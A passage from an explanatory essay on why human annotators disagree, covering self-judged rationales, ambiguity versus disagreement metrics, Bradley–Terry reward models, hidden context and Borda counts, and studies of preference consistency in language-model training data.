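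Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostic is "evidence toward, not a proof of, human label variation". Two raters might approve each other's reasons because they use the same shortcut, such as counting the words the two sentences share, or because they learned from the same examples. Specialists and novices could also form separate groups. The evidence in this dataset is weaker than even that caveat implies, because of the self-judgments and the differences in severity.

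### What a stated reason is worth

Raters who decide a month later whether to approve their own reasons are in effect rating the item again. This can catch slips, like the mistake about "savor", but not a misconception the rater still holds. Reasons still have an advantage over repeated labels, because other people can see the misconception in them. None of the other three judges approved the reason given for contradiction.

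Letting other raters decide causes a different problem, because it would reject some sincere minority views. If a label needed approval from at least two of the other three raters, 236 labels would fail instead of 129. The rule can also choose a side when opinion is evenly divided. In the "savor" example, two judges favored neutral and two favored entailment, but the rule keeps neutral and drops entailment. One of the judges who favored entailment had originally chosen neutral, and two of the other three approved the reason that judge had given for it, so neutral passed.

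That rater may not have been correcting an error. The judges read everyone's reasons together, so a rater might reject their own because someone else's was more persuasive, or because it looked poor by comparison. Zuo and colleagues found that presenting reasons together affects how language models score them. One version of Llama gave its own reasons an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when it was shown them one at a time, but 0.65 when it was shown all of its reasons for an item together. People may behave differently, and VariErr has no comparison group that judged its own reasons in isolation.

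Reasons are also easy to produce. Zuo and colleagues allowed their models to decline if a label had no reasonable justification, yet three of the four models justified all three labels for every sentence pair, while the human raters justified an average of 1.76. A plausible reason shows only that someone could defend the label, so it is weak evidence that the label is valid.

Zuo and colleagues trained two small language models on the VariErr labels and compared their predictions with the labels of 100 crowd workers on other sentence pairs. Removing the self-rejected labels from the training data made the predictions worse, and the KL divergence between them and the crowd's labels rose from about 0.17 to 0.25. We might expect the opposite if the rejected labels were all errors. But the result doesn't prove that they were valid, because the crowd's labels contain errors too, and a model trained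 on the uncorrected labels may have learned to predict some of the same mistakes.

A rater can also choose a label on instinct and then make up a reason to defend it. VariErr's raters wrote their reasons when they first labeled the items, which is better than having someone else guess them but doesn't rule this out. A made-up reason might sound sensible both to its author and to others a month later.

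We can test a rater's reason by changing what it refers to. If a rater says that "Whatever you say, boss" is offensive because it is sarcastic, they should be less likely to mark the same words as offensive in a conversation where the writer is clearly sincere. If their label stays the same, sarcasm probably wasn't the real reason. A rater who passes the test may still be mistaken, but we know what their label depends on.

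Where the correct answer is known, researchers can test whether sharing reasons helps people find it. *Cicero* (2019) describes a system in which crowd workers debate their answers in real time. The system raised workers' average accuracy in extracting relationships from text by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed people only general justifications. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, also found that discussion can make answers more accurate. When the correct answer is unknown, however, a group that reaches agreement may have corrected a mistake or merely followed its most persuasive member.

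### Removing one cause at a time

Another approach is to remove one possible cause of disagreement and see how much disagreement is left. Chen and Zhang (2023) tried this in *Judgment Sieve*, using separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement. Their crowd workers rated either the similarity of two words or the toxicity of a Wikipedia discussion comment. Each worker marked the range of ratings they would accept instead of giving one number.

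The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, because people who are unsure accept more ratings. For disagreement, Chen and Zhang compare how much the ranges overlap with how much they would overlap by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement of rater A with rater B is

(length of the overlap / width of A's range) − width of B's range

Suppose A and B both accept ratings from 0.2 to 0.4. Their agreement is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If they both accept ratings from 0.1 to 0.9, their agreement is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because such wide ranges would mostly overlap anyway. If A accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and B accepts 0.6 to 0.8, the agreement is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Disagreement is the negative of agreement.

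This definition of ambiguity covers only the uncertainty that raters notice. If two raters read an item differently and neither notices the other reading, both will mark narrow ranges and the item will score high on disagreement.

Chen and Zhang addressed ambiguity by adding context, either an example sentence for each word or the comment that the Wikipedia comment was replying to. To address disagreement, they had small groups of other workers discuss items on which their ratings differed and propose rules, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." They added five of these rules to the instructions for toxicity and six to those for word similarity.

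Each task had 50 items and three groups of 25 workers. One group rated the items with the original instructions, one with context and one with the guidelines, so each item received about five ratings from each group.

| Change from the original ratings | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the five most ambiguous items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the five most disputed items, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
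| Disagreement on all 50 items, with context | +2.1% | +3.5% |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the benefits. Chen and Zhang selected the items with the highest scores in the original ratings, and with only five ratings per item, some of those scores were high by chance. Scores that were high by chance would tend to fall with new raters even if nothing else changed. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the other remedy also used new raters and didn't significantly lower the same scores. Having a second group of workers rate the same items with the original instructions would have shown how much of the drop to expect by chance.

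The results for all 50 items avoid this problem. Context significantly reduced ambiguity in both tasks, while the guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement in either. Chen and Zhang also simulated a targeted approach that gave context to the most ambiguous items and guidelines to the most disputed ones. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. The simulation changed the ratings of at most 10 of the 50 items, so an overall effect was unlikely to reach significance.

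Context can also reveal ambiguity that raters had missed. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when the example sentence for "bank" was about a river bank. Most raters had presumably been thinking of the financial kind, and were certain earlier because they hadn't noticed the other meaning.

In the toxicity task, seeing the earlier comment made people more certain of their ratings but did not make them agree more. We would expect this if they had different standards for toxicity, because context can clarify what a writer meant without changing how much rudeness a reader tolerates. But the earlier comment is only one piece of context, and raters may still have made different assumptions about who the writers were or how they usually spoke to each other.

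Disagreement that disappears after new guidelines is harder to interpret, because raters can follow the rule about policies without changing their minds about what is toxic. Chen and Zhang also note that discussion may not settle a disagreement when context is missing, so their method adds context first.

A project could show the earlier comment to a random half of the raters and ask all of them to explain their ratings. Raters who saw the comment should give fewer reasons based on guesses about the conversation, such as "they are probably friends". If those raters still disagree and mostly cite different standards, ambiguity becomes a less likely explanation for their disagreement.

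## Preference comparisons used to train language models

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The item is the pair of answers, and the label is the one the rater preferred. Comparisons remove one cause of poor fit, because a severe rater and a lenient one make the same choices if they rank the answers alike. Raters still disagree about which answer is better, and the usual method treats their disagreement as noise.

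### One score per answer

A reward model, whose scores guide the language model's training, is usually a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 when the model gave A a 73% chance and 1.31 when it gave A a 27% chance. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

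This is a single-truth model with a hidden score in place of a hidden label. Each answer has one score for all raters, and choosing the lower-scoring answer counts as an error. Such errors are most common when the scores are close, so a 60–40 split corresponds to a small difference in quality, of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 points.

### A test with three answers

The formula implies that the log odds of choosing A over B equal r_A − r_B. With a third answer, C, the differences add up:

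(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C

The log odds of A over C must therefore equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. We can check this without knowing the scores.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Then 60% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. The odds in the first two comparisons are 1.5 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If we fit the model to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it predicts about 57% for the first two and 63% for the last.

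The same failure can occur when everyone shares one ranking. Suppose everyone thinks A is better than B and B is better than C, but each choice has a 40% chance of being wrong, however far apart the answers are in quality. All three comparisons again come out at 60%. Careless raters could produce this error rate by reading only 20% of the comparisons and guessing on the rest. The model fails because its predicted error rate falls as the difference in quality grows.

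*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons fits the model. But any test that uses only the share of raters choosing each answer cannot distinguish the two groups from the careless raters.

A good fit is no more decisive. Suppose every rater has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake, and the rankings have these shares:

| Ranking | Share of raters |
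|---|---|
| A, B, C | 28% |
| A, C, B | 19% |
| B, A, C | 22% |
| B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 13% |
| C, B, A | 8% |

Suppose people have settled but different tastes, and 60% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C and 69% choose A over C. These percentages fit the Bradley–Terry model, which would represent these people as sharing one set of scores and making errors.

The test also needs a lot of data. To distinguish 60% from 69% in the first example at two standard errors, we would need about 300 judgments of each of the three pairs. If a dataset has only two answers to each prompt, we can't test a single prompt, because we can always choose two scores that match the split exactly. A neural network has to score every prompt with the same weights, so it may still fit badly overall, but the cause could be the network itself.

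### One comparison per rater

Suppose each rater makes a single comparison and leaves. If a share w of raters belong to a group that chooses A with probability p₁, and the rest choose A with probability p₂, the dataset reveals only

P(A over B) = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂

As with the 70–30 split among raters who label a comment once, a 60% preference for A could come from two groups with fixed choices, a single population in which everyone wavers, or two equal groups that choose A 90% and 30% of the time. More raters would not show which explanation is right, because the data don't link one choice to another.

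We can learn more if we assume that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. With n answers, two groups have 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 score differences for each group, and the groups' relative size. The data provide n(n − 1)/2 frequencies, one for each pair of answers. Three answers give five unknowns but only three frequencies, while five answers give nine unknowns and ten frequencies, which may be enough. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies this problem. It calls such a mixture "generically identifiable" if the scores that can't be recovered form a set of measure zero, meaning that scores drawn at random would almost never fall in it. Even then, finding the groups depends on assuming that each group's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and those of the careless raters above don't.

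Several comparisons from the same rater are much more informative. If every rater in the three-answer example judged all three pairs, we would expect:

| Choices by one rater | Two groups | One ranking, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with A, B, C | 60% | 22% |
| Consistent with C, B, A | 40% | 6% |
| Consistent with another ranking | 0% | 48% |
| Circular, such as A over B, B over C, C over A | 0% | 24% |

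A few dozen raters would be enough to tell these two explanations apart. But the table would not show whether the 40% have different tastes or share a misconception, because they would rank the answers consistently in either case.

Real groups also contain noise, which makes their scores harder to recover. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to complete rankings. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a mixture of these models is not identifiable when the number of groups is at least (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of answers. With three answers, a mixture of two groups is therefore not identifiable, even if every rater ranks all three. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that two groups are identifiable with four or more answers.

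### Hidden context and Borda counting

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show what a reward model learns when it treats different raters as one. Their result applies to any "hidden context", which they define as information that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes a rater's identity, the instructions the rater received if the developers don't record them, and passing lapses of judgment, so the concept covers both differences of opinion and noise.

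With unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count if it can give any score to any answer. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count:

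| Answer | Chosen over the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If the dataset had not included C, A would have scored higher than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can fail to select an answer that beats every other one head to head.

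Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. These raters would be labeling carefully and deliberately, but their labels would not match their opinions.

Choices also don't show how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant is worth −1 point to 80% of customers and 10 points to the other 20%. Its average value is then −0.8 + 2 = 1.2 points. If it were worth only 2 points to the 20%, the average would be −0.4. In both cases 80% of customers choose an answer that omits the grant, so the reward model learns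 to favor that answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value from preference comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar proof for users of different types and shows that information about the raters is necessary.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that return a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They then calculate

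r² = variance of mean scores / (variance of mean scores + average variance within answers)

An r² of 1 means that the answers' text accounts for all the variation in scores. The test data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When the score distributions were normal, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version, which gave a probability to each of several fixed scores, produced values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order.

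Both versions correctly show more hidden context in the combined data. But r² is 0.53 for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, so no fixed cut-off could show that a dataset has several standards. The hidden context in this test was also a difference in instructions, which meant that raters were answering different questions. A low r² is therefore compatible with ambiguity as well as pluralism.

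### Reward models that infer the rater's preferences

Some reward models let the scores depend on a hidden description of the rater, z:

P(A over B | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mixture model's z, the rater's group, with a vector of real numbers. An encoder uses several of a rater's comparisons to estimate a distribution for z. A second part of the model uses z to predict that rater's other choices, and the two parts are trained together. Beyond the data needed for ordinary reward modeling, the method requires only a record of which comparisons came from the same rater.

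In the three-answer example with two groups, seeing one choice would let the model predict the rater's other choices perfectly. If everyone shared one ranking and made errors 40% of the time, seeing an earlier choice would not improve predictions, and no model could exceed 60% accuracy. Better predictions for a known rater are therefore evidence of stable differences between raters. Those differences may include habits, such as always choosing the longer answer without reading it.

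Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language data with simulated raters. They used an existing dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty to simulate one rater who always preferred the more helpful answer and another who always preferred the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the underlying language model, the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% of choices correctly and their method predicted 75%. With four simulated raters, Bradley–Terry predicted 53% correctly and their method predicted 61%.

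Bradley–Terry was almost bound to do poorly, because Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons on which all the raters agreed. When two raters disagree on a comparison, a model that predicts the same choice for every rater must be wrong about one of them. The experiment shows that the method can find groups when they exist, but not how often real raters form such groups.

### Why raters choose different answers

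Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreement among real raters in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when raters favored different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

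They read a sample of these pairs and assigned each one or more of ten causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Views of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
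| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". The table only partly supports this, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, as the linguist in the study of offensive tweets did from the tweets. Three of the researchers agreed moderately well about the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), but none of the ten causes is carelessness. The last category covers mistakes in the language model's answers, which some raters may miss and others may forgive.

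Differences in taste can also be hard to separate from ambiguity. One prompt is a request to explain Schrödinger's cat, and the two answers differ in technical level. Raters might disagree because they prefer different kinds of explanation, or because one imagines a physics student asking and another imagines a child. Stating who was asking could resolve the second kind of disagreement.

Reward models' scores tend to obscure disagreement among raters. One model was trained to predict the average helpfulness score, from 1 to 5, that raters gave each answer in HelpSteer2. Its scores for two answers differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, and by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The difference was still 0.86 points when most raters called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict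 a distribution of scores, and these were better at identifying the divisive pairs.

### Choices that hide a tie

A rater who likes two answers equally may still have to choose one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparison data can distinguish lasting differences between raters from ties hidden by a forced choice. For example, a 60–40 split in favor of A could mean that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and choose at random.

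*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of answers before choosing. Agreement was higher among raters who reread the text and lower among those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice. The paper interprets the back-and-forth as indecision, which would fit a hidden tie, but an unusually difficult pair could also cause it.

Forced choices cause a related problem when developers use a language model as a judge and check its ratings against people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choices with "response sets", in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. They describe the forced choices on an item as

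O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* contains the share of raters who would endorse each response set after careful reading. E describes how often inattention changes those sets, and F describes how raters choose when they find several options reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody makes an error, we can recover θ* from O only if every possible response set has its own option. A yes-or-no question about toxicity does not meet this condition, but adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable would meet it.

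Suppose people consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a set of comments, but usually choose "toxic" when they have to pick one. One judge also considers both labels reasonable but picks "not toxic", and a second judge considers only "toxic" reasonable. The second judge always matches the majority label and the first never does, even though the first is closer to people's view of which labels are reasonable.

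The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In simulations for the earlier version, rater error usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did, because rater error distorted only the human ratings, while forced choices also distorted the judges' ratings.

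Response sets can reveal ties, but θ* would still include any mistake that a careful rater repeats.

### Repeated comparisons

Repeating comparisons with the same raters would show how much of their disagreement is noise, but very few studies have done this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say that raters rarely judge the same output twice in widely used datasets. They analyzed two datasets of scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which some raters scored identical or very similar texts. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical cases in PRISM, the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

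In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, but their consistency doesn't make the new verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters with different ideas of what "helpful" means can each be consistent.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants did repeat actual choices. They compared two answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days to judge 75 of the comparisons again, and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. They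 could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 24 cases may be ties instead of reversals. Each person judged only answers to their own questions, so the 68% can't be compared with agreement between raters.

Even this small result suggests how much disagreement noise could produce. If all the changes were reversals and everyone was equally inconsistent, a self-disagreement rate of 32% would mean that people choose against their usual preference 20% of the time. Four raters with the same usual preference would then split on

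1 − (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 59%

of pairs. Using only the "much better" choices, the figure would be about 49%. Both are higher than the 39% of pairs with diverging preferences in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref used different people and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues left out pairs with only slight preferences. But without repeated choices from MultiPref's own raters, we can't tell how many of its 39% reflect lasting differences in what people prefer.
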